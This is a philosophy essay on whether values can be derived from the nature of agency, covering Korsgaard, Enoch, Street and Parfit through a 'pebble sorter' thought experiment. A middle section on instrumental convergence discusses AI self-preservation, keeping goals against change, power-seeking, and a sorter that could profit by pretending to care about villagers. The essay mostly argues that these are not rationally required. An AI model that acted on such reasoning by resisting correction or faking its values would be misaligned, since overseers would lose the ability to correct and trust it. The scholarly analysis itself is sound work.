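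**The third step** has troubled even sympathetic readers, because the source of a thing's value needn't be valuable itself. A monarch can make people knights without being one. Korsgaard no longer relies on a general principle that the source of value must be valuable. She now argues that we normally show that we value people by treating what they choose or care about as worth pursuing. You treat your own interests this way just because they are yours, so she concludes that you already value yourself.

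This is an improvement, and it describes ordinary self-regard well. But it works only for ends we pursue because they are ours, and the sorter has a further reason for pursuing his, namely that 13 is prime.

Korsgaard also gives a version of the argument that starts from our sense of who we are. To choose between desires, you need a description of yourself under which your life seems worth living, such as parent, teacher or citizen. She admits that reflection alone doesn't settle which one. But you need one because you are a reflective creature who can't act without reasons, not because you are a parent or a teacher. She concludes that if any of these identities matters, your humanity must matter too.

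The sorter can accept most of this. "Sorter" is an identity, and without one he would make no heaps. So he values his capacity for choice as a means, just as he values his hands, and he would give up either for enough extra heaps. Korsgaard needs him to value that capacity for its own sake. He can't act without it, but he presumably can't act without oxygen either, and that doesn't commit him to valuing oxygen for its own sake.

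### From oneself to other people

Suppose the sorter comes to value his own humanity. Korsgaard later conceded that consistency still doesn't require him to value yours. He must accept that your humanity matters for you in the way that his matters for him, but he can do so just as a chess player can accept that her opponent has every reason to win, without wanting to help.

To close the gap, Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language that only one person could ever understand, because nothing would distinguish using its words correctly from merely seeming to. She thinks that reasons, too, must be something people can share. If someone calls your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring them, and you will probably feel that you owe them an excuse.

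In Korsgaard's main example, a person torments a stranger, and the stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Korsgaard says the tormentor would not just dislike it but resent it, and would think that the other person was obliged to stop. He would think this because he is *someone*, as the stranger is too.

Suppose the sorter pulls down a woman's cottage to get at the pebbles in its walls, and she asks him the same question. If he cares only about heaps, he can answer that he would hate it because it would damage his heaps, and that people should never interfere with sorting. If he also values his own humanity, the question is harder to dismiss, because he would object for his own sake too. But he might still want someone who treated him this way to stop without thinking that person had any reason to.

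Korsgaard thinks that by hearing the woman's words as words rather than noise, he has already acknowledged that she is someone. Perhaps he has, but understanding the reason someone offers you doesn't commit you to sharing it. Enemies who exchange threats, for example, understand each other very well.

### Velleman's thinner aim

David Velleman tries to assume less. In *How We Get Along*, he compares people to improvising actors who play themselves, each doing what would make sense coming from the person they really are. On his view, making sense is an aim of all action, not just something we happen to care about.

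Someone might doubt that, since people occasionally choose to act in ways that fit neither their own picture of themselves nor anyone else's. But the sorters can accept it, because sorting is what makes sense for a sorter to do. If one of them dropped his pebbles to rescue a drowning human child, neither he nor his neighbours would understand why.

The aim of acting intelligibly guides our choice among things we already have some motive to do. We don't try to do as many intelligible things as possible, so our other motives still have to supply most of our ends.

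Velleman claims only that practical reasoning is "pro-moral", meaning that it favours morality without requiring anyone to act morally, and he calls the result a "Kinda Kantian" view. People have to make sense to the people they deal with as well as to themselves, which could encourage them to live on shared terms. But it can also discourage reform. A lifelong miser who gave away his fortune would baffle himself and everyone who knew him, and he would be easier to understand if he kept the money.

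Even such a thin aim may not satisfy people who turn to constitutivism because they find objective values mysterious. A review of *How We Get Along* asks why a naturalist should prefer norms built into agency to norms built into the world.

### The shmagent

So far the sorter has disputed what agency involves. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raises an objection that would apply even if Korsgaard were right about that. He imagines someone who listens to her whole argument and replies, in words that Ferrero quotes, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." This person might accept that he can't count as an agent unless he has the aim she describes, but he asks why he should be an agent. He is happy to be a "shmagent", something very similar to an agent but without that aim.

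We would take this attitude seriously in someone who didn't want to play chess. The rules of chess can't give her a reason to start, so the reason has to come from somewhere else. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. If so, the reason to be an agent doesn't come from the nature of agency, and constitutivism can't explain all reasons. Appealing to a broader activity that includes both agents and shmagents wouldn't help, because someone could decline to take part in that too.

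Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, everything we do on purpose is an exercise of agency, including playing chess and giving it up. Second, we can't evaluate agency without exercising it. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether chess is worth her time, but someone who considers whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even a person considering suicide is asking whether there is good enough reason to go on, and if she decides there isn't, she still has to take the means to her end.

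So a shmagent who asks for a reason is already an agent. There could also be beings who have no concern with reasons, but they wouldn't be asking Korsgaard anything. If one of them uttered the words of Enoch's speech, Ferrero thinks this would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot trained to recite them. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) gives up the claim that agency is inescapable but keeps much of this reply. People can stop being agents, but there is no standpoint outside agency from which they could ask what they ought to do.

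Enoch suggests that the shmagent could take part in agency under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero compares this to playing chess at gunpoint. The captive makes legal moves but only pretends to play, since he would cheat or leave if he could. But pretending is something one does on purpose, which already requires being an agent, so nobody can merely pretend to be one.

Enoch's other reply is harder to answer. In *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011), he argues that "you can't help doing this" supports "you should do this" no better than "you do this" does. Suppose every human being were like Quinn's man, who turns on every radio he sees, and couldn't pass a silent radio without switching it on. We wouldn't conclude that radios ought to be on.

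*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* responds that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. That seems right in principle, since thirst can give you a reason to drink even if you had no reason to become thirsty. But constitutivists still have to show that the aim of agency is more like thirst than like the urge to turn on radios, and the fact that agents can't escape this aim doesn't show that it is.

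A related problem is that an agent might have to value something that isn't valuable. Ferrero discusses Barry Stroud's well-known 1968 criticism of arguments against scepticism about the external world. Such an argument may prove that we can't think without believing in a world outside our minds, but this doesn't prove that the belief is true. Similarly, even if Korsgaard showed that nobody can act without valuing humanity, that alone wouldn't show that humanity is valuable.

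Ferrero isn't sure that the criticism carries over to practical questions, and he thinks it would be quite an achievement to show that no rational being could be persuaded to give up a norm. Korsgaard has a more direct answer, because she explains value in terms of valuing and not the other way round. If she is right, humanity's value may consist only in the fact that every valuer must value it. A realist will say that this is the point in dispute.

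### How much an aim can require

Ferrero's defence uses a modest idea of an agent as someone who can act on a view of what there is reason to do, and who can ask for and give reasons. He doesn't try to derive any particular moral norm from it. The pebble-sorters easily qualify as agents in this sense, because they have philosophers and ended a nuclear war by producing a proof.

Suppose we define agency more demandingly, so that only beings who value humanity count as agents. Then the sorters are shmagents, but unlike parrots, they deliberate, argue and plan, and they can ask why they should become agents in this sense. Ferrero's reply doesn't apply to them, because they can ask this without already valuing humanity. He allows for something like this when he says that shmagents might be a problem for particular conceptions of agency, though not for constitutivism in general.

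The thinner the aim, the more agents it covers and the fewer ends it dictates.

| What agency supposedly involves | Does a sorter have it? | What it tells him to value |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the means to one's ends | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| Making sense of oneself (Velleman) | Yes | Whatever fits the sorter he already is |
| Valuing rational nature (Korsgaard) | Apparently not | Himself and everyone else who can choose |

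Silverstein rightly distinguishes the worry that an aim is too slim from the objection about shmagents, but changing the aim to meet one objection tends to make the other worse. Korsgaard would say that she hasn't changed the aim, because she derives the value of humanity from the modest capacity to reflect and choose. If her steps were sound, she would avoid the trade-off, so it matters a great deal that the sorter can reject the second step.

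One might instead call the sorters defective agents, just as a blunt knife is still a knife, but a bad one. Judging things by the standards of their kind goes back to Aristotle, and *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is just his approach in new terminology. But the sorters could accept that they are defective agents and carry on as before, as the bad club member did.

*How and When to be a Constitutivist* (Hanson, 2024) argues that the method suits norms about belief better than moral norms. Examples are at least easier to find for belief. We would hesitate to say that a man believed it was raining if he didn't care at all whether it was, but we wouldn't hesitate to say that a cruel man acts.

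### What follows from valuing anything at all

Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on the values the agent already has. She accepts that valuing an end commits us to the necessary means, but denies that any substantive moral conclusion follows from the mere fact that an agent values something.

Street also thinks Kantians face a dilemma over sentences like "If you are an agent, you must value humanity." The sentence might state a truth about reasons that holds independently of anyone's attitudes, but Korsgaard, like Street, doesn't believe in such truths. Or it might only explain what counts as an agent, much as "To be a parent, you must have a child" is true but gives nobody a reason to have children. In Street's view, someone who took nothing at all to be a reason wouldn't be an agent, but they wouldn't be making a mistake either.

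A Kantian argument from 2019 is an attempt at a third reading. Some things, such as being alive, are necessary for pursuing any end. Even a person who plans to commit suicide has to stay alive until she does it. If we have reason to take the necessary means to our ends, then anyone with an end has a reason to stay alive, whatever the end is. On this argument, such reasons are categorical because they don't depend on any particular desire.

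This is supposed to present Street with a dilemma. If she rejects the instrumental principle, which her own theory relies on, she is left with scepticism about reasons, because she has already rejected realism. If she accepts it, she must also accept these categorical reasons, and then she has no good ground for rejecting Kantianism.

Street can accept these reasons but deny that they are what Kantians wanted. A sorter has a reason to stay alive only so that he can make heaps, and he loses it if his death would produce more heaps. The would-be suicide has a reason to live for perhaps another hour. Kant thought that advice about happiness was hypothetical even though everyone wants to be happy. The 2019 argument is meant only to show that the Kantian project is coherent. It leaves open what else action requires, though freedom is one suggestion. Getting from a reason to protect one's own life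 to a reason to protect anyone else's would require a separate argument.

Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, draws further conclusions from an agent's point of view by using a richer account of it. He imagines Igor, who values his honour and lives in a society with a strict code of honour. When a man insults him, Igor seems to have a reason to challenge the man to a duel. But Street's requirement covers only *necessary* means, and a duel isn't strictly necessary. Igor could instead humiliate the man in some ingenious way, or give a speech that persuades the whole town that honour has nothing to do with fighting.

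Walden thinks Street's theory leaves out the habits of thought Igor absorbed as he grew up, which Walden calls a schema. A schema works like grammar, which shapes our sentences without determining what we say. Igor may be able to think of the speech and the practical joke, but they aren't serious options for him. The duel is necessary given the options he really has, so he has a reason to fight it. Our bodies limit our options in a similar way. A man who wants a sip of tea reaches for the cup without first considering whether to teleport the tea into his mouth.

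Moral upbringing could have the same effect. People who grow up in a decent society may never consider stealing a wallet from an open bag. Walden infers that they have no reason to steal it, even if they could use the money and don't especially value property. Morality would then have authority over them that didn't depend on their particular values.

However, other codes can take hold in the same way. Walden's theory gives Igor a reason to fight a duel, and Walden mentions racist ideologies among the norms that could structure someone's thinking. He also accepts that a professional burglar can train himself out of his moral habits, that people can leave the society that taught them, and that none of this gives anyone reasons to follow an *objective* morality. A sorter who grew up among neighbours who never touch each other's heaps might have no reason to take from a neighbour's heap, but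 his upbringing need not have taught him anything about human beings.

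## Arguing from goals that are useful for almost any other goal

A pebble sorter has to be alive to sort, and he will sort more with better tools and more pebbles, whatever his neighbours taught him. Someone who wants to cure malaria or collect stamps also needs to stay alive and will do more with better tools and more resources. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used ideas from microeconomics to argue that any efficient goal-directed system would develop certain subgoals, whatever its main goal, without anyone programming them in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of these subgoals includes surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

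Omohundro and Bostrom were trying to predict how advanced AI would behave, but their list also suggests an argument they didn't intend. If nearly every agent has a reason to stay alive, perhaps every agent ought to value survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that survival is on the list because a system is still running in nearly all the futures where it achieves its goal, not because life is desirable in itself.

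### A machine that gains by shutting down

Suppose a sorting machine can make 40 more prime heaps before it wears out. If it shuts down today, mechanics can use its parts to repair two other machines, and each of those will make 30 more heaps.

| Choice | Heaps it makes | Extra heaps the others make | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Shut down | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A machine that values only prime heaps will shut itself down, even though its survival is worth 40 heaps to it. If it also valued survival for its own sake, at the equivalent of 30 heaps, running would score 70 and it would stay on. The usefulness of survival doesn't add those 30 points, because the table already counts it in the 40.

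Instrumental value also ends when the goal is met. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for it to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk. Once you have the milk, nothing the machine wants depends on its continuing to exist.

Even if a thing is useful for a great many goals, that doesn't show that we ought to value it for its own sake. Money helps with almost everything people want to do, but a miser who comes to love it for its own sake hasn't discovered anything about it that other people missed. Survival also isn't useful for every possible goal, since one of Street's two organisms values only its own death.

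Something can also be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Bostrom argues that because certain things would help agents achieve their goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, resists this step. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her child puts her career at risk, but she isn't mistaken about how to achieve her goals.

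### What randomly chosen desires favour

Survival and resources might still be a good bet for an agent we know nothing about. Gallow tests this by supposing that the desires of a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, are picked at random. Her desires assign a number to each complete way the world might turn out. We expect the same number for every world, and we think the actual number is as likely to be above that expectation by any given amount as below it by the same amount. We also learn nothing about her numbers for other worlds from her number for one.

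Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one option as any other. So if she can only live or die, and there are no later choices to consider, she is as likely to prefer dying as living. Her desires also assign values to the worlds in which she is dead, and nothing in the set-up makes those values lower. Gallow also proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. So there is no means that every possible agent has most reason to take.

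He does find three biases, and the numbers below apply his method to small cases.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, and the other two are coin tosses, each between two different outcomes. If the strength of her desire for each outcome is drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve), she picks the certain option about 36.6 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 31.7 per cent. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random numbers, so it tends to be less extreme than the value of the certain option. The certain option is therefore more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst.

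**Keeping more choices open.** Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, which come one a day. Today's prize is her favourite one time in five, so she waits four times in five.

Suppose Sia will later either build a tower or dig a hole, and a pill would make her certain to prefer the tower. If she refuses the pill, she can choose either the tower or the hole with her current desires. If she takes it, she gets the tower with changed desires. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one she now ranks highest, she will refuse the pill and keep her current desires two times in three.

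None of these is a bias towards survival or resources. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or fire a revolver that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with firing the revolver, because only those plans contain later choices. So if she settles on a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, randomly chosen desires are much more likely to favour firing, other things being equal.

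A reader of Gallow's draft objected that his models leave out anything like gaining resources or technology, which would give Sia more control over later events. The reader expected that in a long enough game, most random desires would favour getting that control early. Gallow replied that more plans begin by gaining power, which creates a bias towards it, but that those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which creates a bias against it. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

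Another reader doubted that the numbers for similar worlds should be independent of each other. This seems a serious limitation. If Sia's desires are random in Gallow's sense, we can't infer from her love of a world with 100 prime heaps how she feels about one with 101. A sorter's desires aren't like that, and neither are most people's. Agents who want more of something may well converge on seeking resources more than agents like Sia do.

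But a stronger bias wouldn't help the derivation. It would mean that a larger share of possible desires favour staying alive, but an agent whose desires favour dying isn't making a mistake just because it is in the minority.

### A pill that makes a sorter want heaps of 8

Of the items on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals gets the most support from Gallow's model. It also matters more here than the others, because a derivation is meant to show that the sorters ought to change their goals. If means-end reasoning required every agent to keep its goals, it would rule out that change.

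Suppose a sorter has 800 pebbles. Left alone, it will make 100 prime heaps (say, 75 of 7 and 25 of 11). Someone offers it a pill that will make it want heaps of 8 instead, and it knows it would then make 100 of those. There are at least three ways to score the choice.

| Choice | By what it wants now | By what the pill would make it want | By what it wants when it makes the heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
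| Refuse: 100 prime heaps | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Take: 100 heaps of 8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The usual argument for goal preservation relies on the "now" column. By that score, the sorter should refuse the pill, just as the machine built to make heaps of 91 would keep its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser that considers whether it should care about preserving ecosystems instead. It compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal would lead to more.

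The sorter should take the pill according to the column for what the pill would make it want, but it doesn't have those wants yet. A sorter who already wanted heaps of 8 would refuse a pill that made it want prime heaps, for the same reason. So the argument gives an agent a reason to keep whichever goal it starts with, but doesn't show that the goal is a good one.

The choices score equally in the last column because the sorter gets 100 heaps of the kind it then wants either way. If an agent cared only about this score, it should take a different pill that would make it want pebbles to exist, since it would then be satisfied without doing anything. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss a similar case, in which a machine tampers with the memory that records its progress. They conclude that we would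 then have been wrong about the machine's goal, which must have been a high number in its memory all along rather than the thing the number was supposed to measure.

Keeping a goal isn't always best, even judged by what an agent wants now. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left. She could keep her present goal by pressing the right button forever, but then she would never press the left one, which is all she wants to do.

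### Whether giving up a goal can be irrational

Gallow's result and the argument about paperclips both assume that an agent should judge a change of goals by the goals it has now. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Someone who gives up a worthwhile end for no reason may be ends-irrational. But Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument depends only on means-rationality, which an agent violates by failing to take a required means to a goal it currently has.

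Applied to the pill, their argument goes like this:

1. Until the pill works, the sorter wants prime heaps and isn't neglecting any that it could be making.
2. Afterwards it makes no prime heaps, but it no longer wants any. It wants heaps of 8, and it makes them.
3. So there is no time at which it has a goal and fails to take the means to that goal.

They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, so the agent can have an instrumental reason to keep it. They deny only that an agent who gives up the goal must be irrational. This view resembles the wide-scope reading of the instrumental principle, which allows an agent either to take the means or to drop the end.

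When Southan posted the paper on a forum, several readers objected to the first step. The sorter still wants prime heaps when it reaches for the pill, and it knows that it won't make any unless it keeps wanting them. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to making the heaps, so the sorter acts irrationally as soon as it gives the goal up, even though the heaps go unmade only later. Similarly, a woman who intends to travel on Friday acts irrationally on Monday if she burns her only ticket that day.

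Southan and colleagues anticipated this. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means to your end, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. On Friday the woman still wants to travel and can't, whereas after the pill nobody is left wanting to make prime heaps and unable to do so. In the discussion, Southan added that an agent could foresee that it won't achieve its present goal and still regard this as irrelevant to a future in which it no longer has that goal.

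One reader replied that if you don't care whether something happens, it isn't your goal in the ordinary sense. The dispute seems to depend on this point. With some goals, nothing is lost when you stop caring, as when the chocolate lover loses her taste for chocolate. But a sorter wants there to be correct heaps even if he later stops caring about them, so he sees a future in which he makes only heaps of 8 as one with no correct heaps.

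Southan defines a goal as an end that the agent intends to bring about, but that doesn't remove the problem. Finlay's final formula, IN(4), also gives an agent only those two options, intending the means or giving up the end. While the sorter swallows the pill, it still intends to make prime heaps and believes it must refuse the pill to do so. It has therefore done neither, and the critics seem to be right about the pill.

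The two theories give less reason to criticize the sorter if it drops its goal without using a pill and just stops intending to make prime heaps. Finlay's formula explicitly allows this, whether or not the sorter had any reason to stop. Expected-utility theory is stricter if the sorter chooses to drop the goal, because that choice scores 0 by its present utility function and keeping the goal scores 100. But if the sorter wakes up and no longer cares, there is no choice to score, so neither theory gives grounds for saying that it made a mistake about means.

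Southan says the paper has "a narrow target". An AI might still keep its goals because it happens to evaluate the whole future by its present values, and Southan finds it plausible that people will build such systems. But that would be a fact about those systems that we couldn't infer from instrumental rationality alone.

Another way to resist the argument is to adopt Sergio Tenenbaum's view, discussed in Andreou (2023), that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. A man might work hard on a novel for a month, lose interest and take up the cello, and then drop the cello for ancient Greek. Each day he takes the means to the end he has that day, but after thirty years he has finished nothing. If he wanted all along to finish something, that lasting end explains what went wrong. If he didn't, we may still think he has lived foolishly, but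 it is hard to find a principle about means that he has broken.

### When it pays to change one's values

Means-end reasoning can also recommend a change of goals. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better *by its present utility function* by changing it. They think this condition will usually hold only if the agent cares how others will treat it and the others can at least partly see what it values. Omohundro had already noticed one such case, in which an agent might give itself a desire for revenge even when this leaves it worse off, and let its enemies know so that they leave it alone.

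Suppose some villagers own a quarry. A sorter can make 100 prime heaps without it and 150 with it. Once inside, the sorter could pull down the villagers' houses and use the stones for another 20 heaps. It promises not to, but the villagers can see that it cares only about heaps and would have no reason to keep its word.

| Plan | Do the villagers let it in? | Prime heaps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its values and make a promise | No | 100 |
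| Come to care about the villagers, and let them see it | Yes | 150 |
| Keep its values and successfully pretend to care | Yes | 170 |

Pretending to care about the villagers would be best, but by assumption they would see through it. So the sorter should come to care about them. It can't care about them only for the sake of the heaps, because that concern would disappear as soon as the sorter was inside the quarry. It has to value the villagers for their own sake, enough to leave their houses standing even when pulling them down would mean 20 more heaps.

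The change isn't always necessary or attractive. Agents who deal with each other repeatedly can often rely on reputation, although Miller and colleagues note that a reputation is worth less if an agent can rewrite its values whenever it needs to win back trust. A sorter powerful enough to take the quarry by force doesn't need the villagers' trust. In the 2021 paper about the paperclip maximiser, a stronger AI kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems. Whether the maximiser should obey depends on how many paperclips it expects from each choice.

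Enough competition could greatly change what agents value. Miller and colleagues imagine many equally powerful agents fighting over limited resources, where each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little of what it originally valued. They suggest that the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, and that an agent that at first cared only about paperclips would come to give them only a small weight.

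This comes closer to a derivation than any other argument from instrumental convergence. The sorter begins by caring only about pebbles, reasons correctly about means, and ends up valuing people for their own sake. But the justification for the change was 50 extra heaps. If the villagers had opened the quarry only to someone who loved heaps of 91, the sorter would have had the same reason to start loving those heaps. The agents in the competition likewise converge on whatever values make others treat them well, which could include a taste for revenge.

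The sorter's new concern also outlasts the reason for acquiring it. When the quarry is empty, caring about the villagers no longer produces heaps, but the sorter goes on caring and would refuse a pill that made it stop. If it had instead woken up with the same concern for no reason, it would value the villagers just as much and would have made no mistake about means. Means-end reasoning can show that a new end would serve an agent's old ones, and the agent may even be able to lose the old ones without reasoning badly about means. To show that the villagers are worth caring about, we would need a reason that concerns the villagers themselves.

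## Accepting values that hold whatever an agent wants

The sorter has such a reason if the villagers' lives are simply worth protecting. Normative realists think at least some claims of this kind are true, whatever anyone wants or believes. They start with an end that is worth having, and the reasons to pursue it are also reasons to take the means to it, so they don't need to derive an end from claims about means.

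On a desire-based theory, the fact that penicillin works is a reason for the brother who prefers his sister's death to withhold it. According to a realist, the same fact is a reason for him to give her the drug, because her life is worth saving whether or not he wants her to live.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism more carefully, as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires and feelings of approval as well as judgements. Hitler was morally depraved partly because of his own attitudes, since he would not have been if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists think that, given what he did value, he was depraved regardless of what he or anyone else thought about it.

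A sorter who heard all this would presumably ask why he should believe it.

### The badness of agony

Derek Parfit's favourite argument starts from a reason that hardly anyone denies. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid being in agony later.
2. If desire-based theories were true, some people would have no such reason, because nothing they now want, even after informed deliberation, depends on whether they will be in agony.
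3. So desire-based theories are false.

Many theorists who think reasons depend on desires accept that an amoral person may have no reason to be moral, but it is harder to accept that someone could have no reason to avoid his own agony.

Parfit thinks that being in a state we dislike is bad, but he doesn't think that any sensation is bad in itself. We like some sensations and dislike others, and he thinks we have no reasons for these reactions. Once we are in a state we dislike, or know that we will be, we have a reason to want to avoid it, whether or not we actually want to.

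An obvious reply is that disliking a sensation is just a way of wanting it to stop. Parfit points out that we can want to avoid tomorrow's pain but can only dislike a pain we are feeling now. He adds that we can satisfy a desire to be free of pain either by losing the sensation or by ceasing to mind it, whereas we can't satisfy a dislike. Sobel answers that these differences show only that a dislike isn't a desire about one's pains in general. It could still be another kind of desire, and one that desire-based theorists have good grounds to trust, because a person in agony knows exactly what he wants to be rid of.

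That seems a good answer for present agony. For future agony, Sobel needs something like his transfer principle about later selves, which Shemmer disputes.

Suppose a sorter can collect the same pebbles from a cool stream or from hot ashes. The ashes will burn his hands badly, but he will sort just as well afterwards. If he cares only about heaps of pebbles, he has no preference between the two places. On Parfit's view, he still has a reason to choose the stream if he will hate being burned, so at least one thing is worth avoiding for a reason that has nothing to do with pebbles.

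This reason concerns only the sorter's own pain. To show that he has a reason to spare the villagers, we would have to add that anyone's agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it. A sorter could reject this further claim and still accept that he has a reason to avoid his own agony. Many realists believe the further claim, and it is natural to think that agony is worth preventing because of what it is like, which is the same whoever feels it. A sorting machine that feels nothing has no agony to avoid, so it could have a reason to spare the villagers only if the further claim is true.

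### What deliberation takes for granted

Enoch, who invented the shmagent, is a realist himself. He argued in *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003) that we can't deliberate without relying on normative truths, and that this justifies believing in them.

The argument rests on a comparison with science. We have never seen an electron, but we are justified in believing in electrons because we can't explain what we do see without them. Enoch thinks that deliberating is as important to us as explaining. When people try to decide whether to change careers, they feel as if they are trying to find the right answer, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Taking Morality Seriously* puts it in explaining the argument. They aren't just waiting to see what they will choose. So deliberation commits us to there being right answers, and Enoch concludes that we are as justified in believing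 in them as in whatever we need for our explanations.

Enoch appeals to deliberation only to show that we may believe in normative truths, which he thinks exist independently of it. So his argument doesn't conflict with his objection to Korsgaard that we can't infer what people should do from what they can't help doing.

Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, rejects the comparison with science, partly because electrons must exist if they really are part of the explanation of what we see. We could need to *believe* in right answers in order to deliberate even if there were none, just as a climber may need to believe that she can make a jump that is in fact too far for her. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to avoid resting the case on usefulness of this kind, and argues that believing in normative facts is justified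 because creatures like us need to do so in order to inquire successfully.

Most sorters would probably like Enoch's argument. They would agree that some things are truly worth doing and give sorting as the obvious example. If Enoch is right, it makes sense to ask whether they are mistaken about sorting, but his argument doesn't show that they are.

### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Street thinks realists can't explain how we would have come to know these truths. Her argument depends on natural selection having strongly influenced what people value, and she admits that the details of her evolutionary story are speculative.

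People in most cultures think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. This is not very surprising, since a creature with the opposite values would endanger itself and attack its young, and so leave few descendants. Street thinks we inherit more basic tendencies, of a kind we share with chimpanzees, rather than considered judgements. Selection shaped those tendencies, which then influenced our judgements. If we had evolved to be more like lions, we might see nothing wrong with a male killing another male's cubs.

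The realist must now say how this influence relates to the independent truths about value. If the two are unrelated, most of our beliefs about value are probably false. Trusting our values would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, because we would be right only by luck.

Parfit suggested to Street that natural selection might have favoured the ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Our ancestors would then have survived partly because they could recognise what was really worth doing. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and that there is a better one. Someone who takes a favour as a reason to return it will tend to return it, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The tendency was useful because of what it made people do, whether or not they really had a reason to do it. This explanation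 is simpler because it requires no independent truths about value.

Street considers two ways to avoid this problem. One is that reflection could correct our values. But we can only test our values against other values we hold, and if most of those are wrong, comparing them won't help much. The other is that our grasp of value is a by-product of some more general ability, as our talent for astrophysics presumably is. Street answers that such a specialised capacity is about as unlikely to arise by accident as an eye.

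If a sorter told us that prime heaps are objectively valuable, and that his species had luckily evolved to appreciate them, we wouldn't believe him. He could equally doubt us if we said the same about our children. On Street's constructivism, neither species had to be lucky, because value depends on the valuer.

The realist's best reply may be to point to pain. Evolution made us hate being burned because creatures that hated it took better care of themselves. If Parfit is right that it is bad to be in a state one hates, then our belief that being burned is bad is true, and we can explain how we came to have it without a remarkable coincidence.

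Street answers this with a second dilemma. If pain is a sensation that someone might not mind, it is hard to see why it would be bad for a patient whose medication has made him enjoy it. If pain is by definition something we mind, then its badness depends on our attitude to it, which realists are supposed to deny. But Parfit had already accepted the second option. "If we didn't dislike this sensation, our conscious state would not be bad", he wrote, in a passage that Sobel quotes. He denies that the badness depends on anyone's judging it bad or wanting to avoid it in future. Street may say that this isn't realism as she defined it, because she counts unreflective dislikes as evaluative attitudes. Even so, Parfit's view gives the sorter at the hot ashes a reason that doesn't come from any of his goals.

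However, the reply covers much less than most realists believe. It doesn't explain how we could know that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and it assumes that suffering is bad. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid relying on this sort of assumption by arguing that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma gives them nothing new to worry about. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it.

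Another common response is that Street's argument proves too much. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), many people think it would also undermine realism about reasons for belief, and they find it crazy to suppose that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street is willing to extend the argument to reasons for belief, so this response works only on people who are not. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain how we can know normative truths, and tries to do so.

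### Williamson's cheap realism

Timothy Williamson, who mostly works on logic and the theory of knowledge, thinks philosophers have made all this too difficult. In Williamson (2025), in *Good as Usual*, a collection of his work on the subject, he treats values as much like other features of the world, and argues that we can know about them in similar ways. (The book also criticises the subjectivist assumptions of standard decision theory, according to the publisher's description of *Good as Usual*.)

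Williamson argues against Street in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021). Street's definition of realism requires only that *some* evaluative truth hold independently of our attitudes, and "All good actions are good actions" seems to be one. Williamson admits that this wins the argument rather too easily, and he has a more interesting argument.

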